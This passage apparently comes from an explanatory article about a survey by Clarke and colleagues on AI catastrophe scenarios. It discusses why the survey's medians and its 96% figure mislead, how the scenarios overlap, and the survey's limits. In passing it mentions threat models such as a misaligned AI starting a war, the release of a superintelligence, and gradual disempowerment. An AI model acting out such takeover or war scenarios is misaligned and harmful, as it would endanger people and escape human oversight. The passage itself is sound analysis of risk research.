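Similar medians can hide large disagreements. Answers of 1%, 10% and 60% have the same median as answers of 9%, 10% and 11%. Clarke and colleagues found that individual answers varied greatly, and that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. The 96% figure is less striking than it looks, because six options that share 100% average under 17% each, and someone with only mild preferences could easily give one of them 10%.

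The options also overlapped, since a misaligned AI might start a war and a criminal might release a superintelligence. Clarke and colleagues therefore treated the results only as rough indications. None of the named scenarios was specifically about an AI acting out of spite or a moral judgement against humanity, so there is no separate estimate for either.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents answered it more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their account of gradual disempowerment. Many worked for organisations that study catastrophic risks from AI, so their views may not have been typical of AI researchers. The questions also assumed that a catastrophe had already happened, so a respondent who thought one almost impossible could give the same answers as one who thought it nearly certain.
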